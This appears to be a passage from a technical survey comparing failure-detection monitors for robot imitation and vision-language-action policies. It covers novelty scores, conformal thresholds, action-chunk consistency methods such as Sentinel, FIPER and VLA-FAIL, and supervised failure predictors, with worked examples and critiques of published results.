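| CFM | observation | The flow model's path from observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | observation | The training data contain little evidence about this kind of observation |
| DER | observation and actions | A model of the actions has high uncertainty |
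| SPARC | actions | The planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | actions | Successive action chunks disagree |

PCA-kmeans, from *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), is the simplest of the observation scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the policy's image features to the directions in which they vary most. K-means clustering then groups the compressed training observations around 64 centres, and the score is the distance from a new observation to the nearest centre. The clusters allow for several kinds of normal observation, such as a nut on the table and a nut in the gripper, whereas a Mahalanobis distance uses one average for all of them.

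Random network distillation (RND) comes from reinforcement learning, where *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) used it to reward a program for reaching new situations. It uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and another that learns to reproduce the first one's output on the training data. The score is the squared difference between their outputs, which should be small on familiar inputs and larger elsewhere.

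Suppose the frozen network computes x² and the second network can only learn a straight line. If the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, and its squared error in that range is never more than 0.03. At x = 3, the squared error is 38. A more flexible second network might learn x² exactly, and then the score would be zero everywhere. The 2018 paper acknowledges that a powerful enough training method could find a network that matches the frozen one on every input.

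Xu and colleagues introduced logpZO, which uses flow matching, the method that also generates actions in policies such as π0. Here the model turns observations into noise. An observation O is a vector of image features and robot state, with 274 numbers for Square. In training, the program draws a noise vector Z of the same length and mixes the two:

O(s) = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1

The network f learns to predict the direction Z − O from the mixture and s. At run time, the monitor takes one full step from the new observation and computes the squared length of the result:

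Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Ẑ‖²

The name refers to the log-probability of the noise, which falls as the noise's squared length grows. Computing lopO, the probability of the observation itself, requires an integral that is hard to estimate when the observation has hundreds of dimensions.

Xu and colleagues expect a familiar observation to give something close to an ordinary noise sample. Many small steps would do that, with a squared length of around 274 for Square, but the single step should give a different result. At s = 0, the input contains no noise, so the network's best prediction uses the average noise vector, which is zero. The ideal output is therefore −O, and the ideal score is 0. In practice, logpZO measures how badly the network reproduces its own input with the sign reversed. This is similar to RND and has the same theoretical weakness, because a network that had learned to output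 −O for every input would never raise an alarm.

### A threshold that changes over time

Scores often rise and fall during a normal rollout, for example when the gripper closes. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that changes with the time step. It comes from a method for curves that Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, based on conformal prediction. The calibration has four steps:

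1. Split the successful rollouts into groups A and B.
2. Average the scores of group A at each time step to get a mean curve μₜ.
3. For each rollout in group B, find the largest amount by which its score rises above the mean curve at any step.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate α and sort the n values from step 3. The band width h is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The threshold at step t is μₜ + h. It is one-sided because an unusually low score does not suggest failure. In all the simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues made the band wider at steps where group A's scores varied more.

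In this invented example, group B contains four Square rollouts and α is 0.2, so h is the value at position 5 × 0.8 = 4, the largest of the four.

| | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Largest rise above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of group A | 10 | 20 | 14 | – |
| Rollout B1 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 2 |
| Rollout B2 | 9 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Rollout B3 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 3 |
| Rollout B4 | 14 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
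| Threshold (h = 5) | 15 | 25 | 19 | – |

Suppose the nut slips in a new rollout and the scores are 11, 22 and 24. The alarm sounds at step 150, because 24 is above 19. A constant threshold of 25, the highest score in group B, would miss this failure.

The changing threshold can raise false alarms when the robot is slow. If a successful rollout follows the mean curve 50 steps late, its score at step 150 is 20, which triggers one. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold to avoid this, because a change in conditions can also change the robot's speed.

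The experiments don't settle whether a constant or a changing threshold is better. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a changing one, its average detection time on Square fell from step 352 to step 119, and its results improved in 13 of 16 comparisons. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) later tested a changing threshold with surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. It raised the share of failures caught by logpZO only from 62 to 65 percent, and it lowered the share caught by their own score from 96 to 88 percent.

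### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that a new successful rollout will set off an alarm with probability at most α. The example compares five values, four from group B and one from the new rollout. If all five rollouts come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to have the largest rise. The alarm sounds only if the new rollout has the largest rise, so the chance of an alarm is one in five.

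This argument requires the rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The time steps within a rollout can be correlated to any degree, because the method uses only one number per rollout. It therefore avoids having to convert a false-alarm rate per image into a rate per rollout.

The number of calibration rollouts limits how low the false-alarm rate α can be set. Diquigiovanni and colleagues show that when α is below 1/(n + 1), the band becomes infinitely wide and no alarm can sound. A rate of 5 percent therefore needs at least 19 rollouts in group B. Huang and colleagues used exactly 19, so their threshold was the highest score in any of them. Five of the eight hardware calibrations by Xu and colleagues used only 12 to 18. With 12 rollouts, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 7.7 percent. *Streaming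 Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports no false-alarm rate for its real robot, because five calibration runs are too few to set a threshold for a 10 percent rate.

The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With 19 rollouts and the highest value as the threshold, about one calibration set in seven gives an actual false-alarm rate above 10 percent. An owner who calibrates a robot once can't tell whether their set is one of these.

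The guarantee from successful rollouts alone doesn't limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Agia notes that a guarantee about detection would need failed rollouts as well as successful ones. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the same ranking argument to unsafe situations, and can limit misses to a share ε with as few as 1/ε examples. A limit of 5 percent would take about 20 failures, so the 100 or so unused failures from Square would be plenty. A poor score would still satisfy this limit on misses, but only by raising many false alarms.

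The guarantee also fails when conditions change, because the new rollouts are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compares thresholds across several sets of simulated tasks. A fixed band gave false alarms in 8 to 23 percent of successful rollouts, depending on the set, while a threshold that kept updating from new successes stayed between 8 and 9 percent. The updates have to exclude failures, because the monitor caught only 29 percent of failures when its threshold updated after every rollout, compared with 94 percent when it updated from successes alone. *SAFECAST* (2026) also addresses changed conditions, using contrast sets in both training and calibration.

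### Results in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four robomimic tasks: Square, Can, Transport and Tool Hang. For each task they ran 1,000 ordinary rollouts of a flow-matching policy and 2,000 in which the outside camera suddenly moved up by 10 centimetres, as if somebody had bumped it. This shift lowered the success rate from 85 to 63 percent on Transport and from 77 to 53 percent on Tool Hang. They set all the thresholds using successful ordinary rollouts.

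The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the best score differed between settings and a user would have to choose one in advance. Across 16 comparisons (two accuracy measures in each of eight settings), logpZO was among the top three 11 times, RND 10 times, STAC 9 times and PCA-kmeans 3 times.

The second measure weights the true positive rate by the policy's success rate, which favours monitors that catch many failures. On ordinary Square rollouts, catching failures counts for 90 percent of the result and avoiding false alarms for 10 percent. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO did particularly well on this measure, while RND was better balanced.

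Balanced accuracy also gives full credit for late alarms. *EgoOddball* shows how much this can matter by calibrating a simple clock in the same way as the monitor that Römer and colleagues built. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or beat the monitor's on four of five tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, where the clock scored 0.97 and the monitor 0.71. In a separate test with 816 new rollouts, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.50 when every rollout ran for the same length of time, and 0.97 when successful rollouts stopped early.

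Waiting doesn't explain all of FAIL-Detect's accuracy, because logpZO usually raised its alarms before the average successful rollout would have finished. logpZO was also faster to compute, taking 0.04 seconds per time step on Square, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which draws 256 action chunks from the policy each time. At 20 steps per second, the robot would take 29 steps while STAC computed one score. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their hardware tests because it was too slow.

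### When every rollout looked like a failure

The hardware tests used a two-armed robot. In one task it had to fold a red towel twice and push it into a corner of the table. In the other it had to set a fallen cup upright, wipe up the spill with a towel and put the towel back. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 74 percent, similar to the result in simulation but based on far fewer rollouts. One of the tests contained only two failures, so the true positive rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

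Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions. For the folding task, they crumpled the towel at the start and put a blue spatula next to it. For the spill, they used a green towel, although the demonstrations contained only white and grey ones. The policies still often succeeded:

| Changed condition | Policy | Success rate in 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Crumpled towel and spatula | flow matching | 58% |
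| Green towel | diffusion | 52% |
| Green towel | flow matching | 76% |

When the thresholds came only from rollouts in familiar conditions, most scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every rollout as a failure, with true negative rates close to zero. A monitor that stopped all 50 rollouts of the flow-matching policy with the green towel would have raised 38 false alarms. The camera bump in simulation hadn't caused a comparable problem, perhaps because it came partway through and affected only one camera.

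Xu and colleagues reply that these successes were of poor quality. The robot was often slow or jerky, and the scores were higher than for ordinary successes, so they suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. This suggestion has some merit, because Higham and colleagues also found that a policy can succeed clumsily in a changed scene, and an owner might want to know about that.

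But the high scores can't be used to defend the alarms, because the question is whether high scores indicate poor performance. logpZO, PCA-kmeans and several of the other scores use only the observation, so a green towel could raise them from the first image, before the robot has moved. People who hadn't seen the scores could test the explanation by rating how well the robot performed in each success. If the explanation is right, the clumsiest successes should have the highest scores, even when the towel is always green. Xu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

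Their remedy also fits poorly with this explanation. They set a new threshold using successful rollouts from each changed condition, which improved the results. This treats the clumsy successes as examples of how a rollout should go. The owner must also know that conditions have changed and run the robot without a reliable monitor until it has succeeded often enough. With the green towel and the diffusion policy, which succeeded 52 percent of the time, collecting 19 successes would take about 37 attempts, 18 of them failures.

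Later tests by other groups also suggest that novelty causes the false alarms. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, the novelty scores logpZO and RND had high false-alarm rates, with average true negative rates of 58 and 54 percent. A score based on disagreement between two copies of the policy reached 81 percent. The thresholds for all three scores were set from successes alone.

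*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) introduces a dataset that contains both harmless anomalies, such as somebody walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. The researchers found that FAIL-Detect raised too many alarms because it couldn't tell the two apart. Their own novelty detector had the same problem. On a soldering task, its true negative rate fell by 23 percentage points when they counted harmless anomalies as normal instead of as something to detect.

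### Which failures look new?

FAIL-Detect is mostly novelty detection with a better threshold. It distinguishes success from failure only when choosing rollouts for calibration, which controls how often a normal success sets off the alarm. Nothing in the method makes the score rise more for a failure, such as a slipped nut, than for a harmless change, such as a green towel. It detects failures when they look new and successes don't, which was often true in the simulated tasks.

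Huang and colleagues show where this stops working. They tested adapted versions of logpZO and RND on 320 failures in four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. They caused 230 of the failures deliberately to compare different types. They set the thresholds using successful rollouts, and both scores gave false alarms in 2.5 percent of the 80 successful test rollouts. The table shows failures caught using the wrist camera. The last column is their own score, which also learns only from successful demonstrations.

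| Failure | logpZO | RND | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood over the camera image (both simulated tasks) | 40 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Unusual starting position | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle slips | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ring slips | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gripper drifts sideways with the ring | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Camera image freezes | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
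| All 320 failures | 62% | 42% | 96% |

Blood on the image and an unusual starting position make a single observation look different. A frozen camera image may look normal because the camera recorded the same view a moment earlier. A monitor can identify it as suspicious only if it also has the robot's movement commands. However, logpZO caught all ten sideways drifts in another task, inserting a shunt, so detection also depends on how a failure looks in a particular scene.

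The score that Huang and colleagues developed uses a flow model like the one in logpZO, but measures how unlikely the current image is given the previous few images and the commanded actions. A monitor trained on successes alone can therefore catch failures that look familiar in a single image. What it learns about those successes matters more than the lack of failures in its training data. Without the commanded actions, the share of failures caught fell from 96 to 83 percent.

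Even this score detects failures instead of predicting them. Huang and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it came after the failure had begun, and the average delay was about one second. FAIL-Detect's alarms often come at a similar point. On the real robot, for example, logpZO raised one alarm as the second fold of the towel was failing. Xu and colleagues found that the trained scores sometimes depended mostly on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

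It is less clear whether harmless changes would trigger false alarms from the score by Huang and colleagues. The 80 successful rollouts used to measure its false alarms contained no deliberate changes. In a task where the robot pulled back tissue, one type of failure was a stray needle in the scene. The score flagged all ten rollouts with the needle, but the test didn't include any rollouts in which the robot succeeded despite an extra object.

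## What do the policy's own actions reveal?

A monitor that examines the proposed action chunk may detect an unlucky sample before the arm moves. Sentinel (2024), FIPER (2025) and VLA-FAIL (June 2026) all take this approach. None needs failed rollouts, and each combines the actions with a second signal. They differ in how they measure the actions and in whether one suspicious signal is enough to raise an alarm.

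### Why a wide spread is not the same as uncertainty

The chunks sampled for one observation can scatter because the policy has no good plan or because there are several good ways to do the task. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and the nut, and demonstrators passed it 10 centimetres to the left as often as 10 centimetres to the right. The table compares three policies by where their sampled chunks pass the cup.

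| Policy | Where the chunks pass | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows one route | All 10 cm to the left | 0 cm | 0 bits |
| Knows both routes | Half 10 cm to the left, half 10 cm to the right | 10 cm | 1 bit |
| Knows neither route | Evenly spread between the two | 5.8 cm | 3 bits |

The standard deviation is largest for the policy that has learned both valid routes, and smaller for the one that often plans to drive into the cup. Entropy ranks the policies correctly. Computing it means dividing the space into cells (here 2.5 centimetres wide), finding the share p of the samples in each cell, and summing −p log₂ p over the cells. The distance between occupied cells doesn't affect the result. Entropy is still an imperfect measure, because eight equally good routes in separate cells would also give 3 bits.

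*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested an alarm based on the variance of sampled chunks. The alarm caught only 26 percent of the failures on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. It also worked poorly on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, because variance could be high in both successes and failures.

Sampled actions can also agree when the policy lacks training data for a situation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* separates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in observations and in the generation of actions, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. Repeated sampling from one fixed model mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty. Its method therefore makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how much the resulting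 predictions differ.

### Sentinel: do successive plans agree?

If a policy plans h actions and the robot carries out k of them before replanning, the old and new plans overlap for h − k actions. Sentinel, the monitor by Agia and colleagues, compares the two plans over those actions. A policy may reasonably plan to pass an obstacle on either side, but it shouldn't keep switching sides.

Two single chunks can differ by chance, so Sentinel draws a whole batch at each replanning step and compares the batches. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are chunks from the earlier batch, y and y′ are chunks from the later one, and s measures how similar two chunks are, the squared distance is

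D² = average s(x, x′) + average s(y, y′) − 2 · average s(x, y)

To see how this works, let s be 1 for two chunks that pass the cup on the same side and 0 otherwise.

| Earlier batch | Later batch | D² |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

A sudden switch from left to right gives the largest distance. But the distance also rises when the policy settles on the left after sampling both routes, and a successful rollout has to settle on one route at some point. Römer and colleagues argue that this makes the measure unreliable on tasks with many valid choices.

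Sentinel adds up the distances from the start of the rollout. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful rollouts (50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real one). Summing the distances makes Sentinel sensitive to slight jitter that lasts the whole rollout.

Comparing chunks can detect what Agia and colleagues call erratic failures, in which the plans conflict over time. They call all other failures task progression failures. In these, the policy acts consistently but doesn't complete the task. The arm may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons about the robot's progress and then outputs "ok" or "failure". An alarm from either half of Sentinel stops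 the robot.

The video is necessary. Given only a single image, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, flagged every successful box-closing rollout as a failure. With video, it cleared 91 percent of them, meaning it raised no alarm. The table shows the shares of failures caught and successes cleared. The chair test had only 20 rollouts.

| Test | Chunk comparison | Video model | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mainly erratic failures | 99% caught, 94% cleared | 77% caught, 91% cleared | 100% caught, 87% cleared |
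| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80% caught, 90% cleared | 90% caught, 100% cleared | 100% caught, 90% cleared |

When the box size changed, the policy's success rate fell to 41 percent. The chunk comparison did not flag 93 percent of these successes, whereas the novelty scores flagged them all. An action signal can therefore indicate that a policy is succeeding in an unfamiliar scene.

In another set of simulated tests, most failures were of the consistent kind. The chunk comparison caught only 44 percent of them. Adding the video model raised this to 93 percent but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

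Later tests make it less clear how much of Sentinel's accuracy comes from the disagreement between chunks. Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90 percent on PushT. Römer and colleagues got 71 percent on the same published rollouts when they added up only the latest 15 distances instead of all of them. They also averaged over several thresholds, so the comparison isn't exact. But a sum of all the distances grows with the length of the rollout, and even the clock in *EgoOddball* did well on PushT, so much of the original result may be due to failed rollouts being longer.

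### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, uses entropy instead of comparing successive chunks. At each replanning step it draws between 30 and 256 chunks, depending on the task, and works out where each would put the gripper. For every future step i, it divides the space into cells and computes the entropy of the planned positions. The action-chunk entropy is the sum over all H steps in the chunk:

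E(i) = −Σ p(c, i) log₂ p(c, i), summed over the cells c

action score = E(0) + E(1) + … + E(H − 1)

Here p(c, i) is the share of sampled chunks that put the gripper in cell c at step i. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration rollouts.

Treating the steps separately keeps the calculation manageable. With eight cells in each of three directions, one step has 512 cells, but a joint histogram over eight steps would have about 5 × 10²¹, far too many to fill with a few dozen samples. The simplification loses information about how each chunk moves from step to step. If half the chunks are on the left and half on the right at every step, the score is the same whether they all stay on their own side or all switch sides halfway through.

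FIPER's other signal is novelty. It applies random network distillation to the policy's embedding, so the score is the distance between the outputs of a trained network f and a frozen network g:

novelty score = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

Single readings are noisy, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent replanning steps. It raises an alarm at step t only if both sums are above their thresholds:

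sum of the last w₁ novelty scores > γ₁(t), and sum of the last w₂ action scores > γ₂(t)

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in five environments. In simulation, the robot pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour, placed a block in a target area, or pushed the T-shaped block. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape or pushed a chair under a table. The researchers also varied conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. In one variation, they twisted the rope around its own axis, which altered how it bent. The change isn't visible in the first image, only after the robot puts down one end of the rope and it springs back.

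On average, both of FIPER's scores were lower for successful rollouts in changed conditions than for failed rollouts in familiar ones, as a useful score should be. The gap was smaller for the action score, so a single reading of it predicts the outcome less reliably.

However, a wide gap between the average scores of successful and failed rollouts doesn't guarantee a good alarm. PCA-kmeans, a clustering score, had a wider gap but left only 24 percent of successful rollouts unflagged. The table gives averages over the five environments.

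| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans (novelty) | 99% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| logpZO (novelty) | 55% | 84% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Sentinel's chunk comparison | 52% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| FIPER's novelty half | 89% | 45% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| FIPER's action half | 92% | 56% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| FIPER | 92% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.65 |

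The action signal alone did better than any of the novelty scores. Adding novelty raised the average balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78, but most of that gain came from the chair environment, where it rose from 0.80 to 0.96. The chair had only 20 test rollouts, so the improvement amounts to about four fewer false alarms on successful rollouts. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for the pretzel, which also had 20 test rollouts, and by at most 0.01 in the three simulated environments, which had 1,500 in total. These results are weak evidence that an alarm needs both signals.

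For each monitor, Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and threshold type with the best average over these same environments, so all the results are probably somewhat optimistic. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 replanning steps. A PushT rollout lasts at most 38 steps and a chair rollout at most 22, so the longer window covers the whole rollout in both tasks. FIPER's sum is then a running total like Sentinel's, although its threshold changes to reflect what is normal at each step.

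### The guarantee and the best result

FIPER has a guaranteed limit on its false-alarm rate for successful rollouts in familiar conditions. The guarantee applies to two types of threshold, a constant one and a band that changes over time. The 0.78 result in the table comes from a third type, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

That threshold considers each step separately, so like a false-alarm rate per image, it doesn't limit the false alarms over a whole rollout.

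The band had the same balanced accuracy of 0.78, but it caught 72 percent of failures instead of 91 percent and correctly left 84 percent of successes unflagged instead of 65 percent. Its alarms also came later, at 0.47 of the maximum rollout length instead of 0.30. Someone who wants the guarantee therefore has to accept more missed failures and later warnings.

Even with the band, the guarantee would not strictly hold in these experiments. Römer and colleagues used the same successful rollouts to train the novelty score and set the thresholds, which violates the proof's assumptions. Many of the test rollouts also took place in changed conditions.

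### VLA-FAIL: one chunk at a time

Drawing dozens of chunks at every replanning step is slow for a large VLA. VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann and colleagues, needs only the chunk that the policy generates anyway. It compares this chunk with the unused part of the previous one. If the robot carries out R actions of an H-action chunk, the inconsistency at replanning step t is

c(t) = average of |aₜ₋₁(R + i) − aₜ(i)| / v

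The average covers the H − R overlapping actions and the three directions of movement. aₜ(i) is the gripper's planned position at action i of the chunk, and v is the range of planned movement in that direction. Dividing by v makes the same disagreement count more in precise work, where movements are small. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.5 when the plan covers 2 centimetres, but 0.025 when it covers 40 centimetres. A minimum value for v prevents sensor noise from dominating the score when the arm is nearly still.

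VLA-FAIL then smooths the result:

s(t) = 0.9 · s(t − 1) + 0.1 · c(t)

Because the score is smoothed, a single change of plan has little effect on it. If the inconsistency jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven replanning steps to pass 0.5. Smoothing reduces false alarms but delays the warning. *ActProbe* combines a similar comparison of single chunks with the overall magnitude of the planned actions.

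VLA-FAIL's other signal is the last-layer Mahalanobis distance described earlier. VLA-FAIL computes a separate distance for each position in the action chunk because the features for the next action differ from those for an action further ahead. It then takes the largest distance. For X-VLA in a kitchen task, using separate statistics for each position raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 1.00.

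Computing both signals adds very little time. Each planning step goes from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both VLAs on six real-robot tasks: stacking blocks, assembling T-shaped pieces into a stack, arranging cups, a longer task with a drawer, another longer task with kitchen objects, and a mixer task that depended on the instruction. Comparing single chunks worked better than Sentinel's comparison of batches on nearly all of these tasks. For X-VLA, Sentinel's measure detected no failures on five of the six tasks, although it used only 32 samples per batch, compared with up to 256 in earlier tests.

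One possible reason is that VLA-FAIL compares only plans the robot has started to carry out. In the cup example, Sentinel's distance rises when a batch changes from half left and half right to all left. If the robot was already going left, VLA-FAIL's score doesn't change, because the new plan continues the old one. The score rises only when the plan for the robot's actual route changes.

### Should an alarm need both signals?

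FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals cross their thresholds (an AND rule), whereas VLA-FAIL and Sentinel raise one if either signal does (an OR rule). Suppose each signal raises a false alarm in 5 percent of successful rollouts and misses 20 percent of failures. An OR rule would then raise false alarms in 5 to 10 percent of successes and miss at most 20 percent of failures. An AND rule would raise false alarms in at most 5 percent of successes but miss at least 20 percent of failures, and possibly 40 percent or more if the signals don't cross their thresholds at the same time.

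Römer and colleagues chose AND, which requires both signals for an alarm, to avoid false alarms in harmless new scenes and when actions scatter briefly during a successful rollout. Seligmann and colleagues chose OR, which requires only one, because their signals detect different failures. Inconsistent chunks indicate jerky movements, while the novelty score is better at detecting a robot that keeps repeating the same attempt or makes a default movement that doesn't fit the scene.

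The sensitivity of the thresholds also matters. FIPER's two halves each catch about 90 percent of failures but raise many false alarms, so it makes sense to require agreement. VLA-FAIL uses strict thresholds. With 20 calibration rollouts and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, each threshold is the highest score in any of those rollouts, and one unusual success can make a signal miss most failures. Römer and colleagues tested both rules with different thresholds:

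| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| AND | constant, stricter | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| OR | constant, stricter | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| OR | separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

With the sensitive thresholds, at least one signal raised an alarm in almost every rollout. With the constant thresholds, at least one signal detected 93 percent of failures, but both detected only 59 percent at the same time. About a third of the failures therefore set off at least one signal but never both together. The claim that failures show up in both observations and actions depends on how sensitive the thresholds are.

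The results for π0.5 in VLA-FAIL show both the benefit and the cost of OR. (For the cup task, the published figures for the two VLAs are identical, which is probably a mistake.)

| Task | Novelty: caught / cleared | Chunk inconsistency: caught / cleared | Either: caught / cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking T-shaped pieces | 53% / 100% | 35% / 100% | 66% / 100% |
| Mixer | 24% / 100% | 17% / 100% | 33% / 100% |
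| Blocks | 3% / 100% | 82% / 86% | 82% / 86% |
| Kitchen | 1% / 95% | 89% / 93% | 89% / 88% |
| Drawer | 61% / 88% | 50% / 75% | 69% / 67% |

On the T-shaped pieces, the two signals caught different failures, so raising an alarm when either signal fired (OR) caught more failures without adding false alarms. In the kitchen, the novelty score added only false alarms. On the drawer task, OR caught 8 percentage points more of the failures than novelty alone but also falsely flagged 21 points more of the successes.

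These tests may underestimate how often OR raises false alarms in changed scenes. Seligmann and colleagues note that the policies failed most of the real rollouts with a changed set-up. That left few successful rollouts in unfamiliar scenes, which are the ones where a novelty score is most likely to raise a false alarm.

LIBERO-Plus provides a better test, because π0.5 usually succeeds there despite the changes. On its object tasks, where π0.5 succeeded 88 percent of the time, chunk inconsistency alone caught 58 percent of failures, and 68 percent of its alarms were correct. Adding novelty with OR raised the share of failures caught to 78 percent but lowered the share of correct alarms to 48 percent. On the spatial tasks, it raised the share of failures caught by less than one percentage point and lowered the share of correct alarms from 64 to 55 percent. As policies learn to handle more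 unfamiliar scenes, adding novelty with OR will probably cause more false alarms.

An owner could keep the combined false-alarm rate of an OR rule at 5 percent by limiting each signal's rate to 2.5 percent. This would require at least 39 successful calibration rollouts instead of 19, and the stricter thresholds would miss more failures. Agia warns that an OR rule can add false alarms and suggests looking for better ways to combine detectors.

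### Confident, consistent and wrong

Neither rule helps when both signals stay low. Seligmann and colleagues name two such cases, a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. *Rewind-IL* (2026), which also uses disagreement between chunks to detect failures, acknowledges that a policy's biases can suppress that disagreement.

*LangForce* (2026) shows how a VLA can learn to ignore instructions. In three of the four sets of LIBERO tasks, each scene has only one task, so a policy can infer what to do from the image alone. On these sets, a model trained without instructions succeeded in 86.0 to 99.6 percent of attempts, close to the 92.0 to 98.8 percent for a model that had them. In the fourth set, several tasks share a scene, and the model without instructions succeeded in only 9.8 percent of attempts, compared with 97.4 percent for the model that had them.

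If a policy has seen a bowl and a mug together only when the task was to pick up the bowl, it may still reach for the bowl when asked for the mug. The novelty score would be low because the camera image is familiar, the entropy would be low because every sampled chunk goes to the same place, and the chunk inconsistency would be low because each new plan continues the last. Gökmen and colleagues observed something close to this in their tests, where often nearly every noise sample sent the arm to the same wrong object.

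Such errors can account for most of a policy's failures. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of a test that required several tasks in a row. It did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time in 12 trials, and chose the wrong target in the other 8. *APT* doesn't report whether the action chunks were consistent, so some of these failures might have set off an action monitor.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* changes the model's weights slightly. This might reveal some confident mistakes, because the altered models could output different actions where training data were scarce. The method is less likely to help if the training data consistently led the model to learn the wrong shortcut, since the altered models would probably use it too.

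A monitor needs information about the task to recognise that the arm is moving smoothly towards the wrong object. Sentinel's video model has this information, so it could catch consistent failures that the chunk comparison missed. But GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. That is soon enough for an arm that has stalled, but a robot that smoothly pours water into the wrong container can do damage long before the model responds.

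## How much do labelled failures help?

A monitor trained only on successes cannot learn to treat a slipping nut as more serious than a green towel. Supervised failure prediction adds examples of failure. Engineers run the trained policy many times without changing it, label each rollout as a success or a failure, and train a small network to predict the label from the policy's internal features or its actions.

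Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) did this for a drone and a grasping arm in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. Their predictor uses the sensor readings so far, and PAC-Bayes theory limits its error rate. The approach resembles the earlier cost bound for the mug policy, but the prior P₀ and the posterior P now cover predictors instead of policies. With m labelled rollouts, a standard bound of this kind holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

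error ≤ training error + √([KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / δ)] / 2m)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has the same role here as the Rényi divergence in the earlier bound. Even if the KL divergence is zero, the added term at δ = 0.01 is 0.27 for 50 rollouts and 0.09 for 500. Farid, Snyder and colleagues also derived separate bounds for false alarms and misses, so an engineer can trade one against the other. All these bounds assume that new rollouts come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. Giving a VLA new instructions will often break that assumption.

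### One predictor for many tasks

*SAFE* trains a single predictor on several tasks and tests it on tasks left out of the training. It has two versions. The first evaluates the policy's embedding e at each step separately, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function σ, and adds up the results:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here g is a two-layer network. The loss is Σ s(t) for a successful rollout and Σ (t − s(t)) for a failed one, so training pushes the score towards 0 in successes and towards its maximum, t, in failures. Each step's output is also included in every later sum, so in a rollout of T steps, the first output counts T times in the loss and the last counts once, which rewards early recognition.

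The second version is an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, whose score stays between 0 and 1. Its loss is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions, with y = 1 for a failed rollout and y = 0 for a successful one:

loss = −Σ [y ln s(t) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s(t))]

Both versions take less than a millisecond per step.

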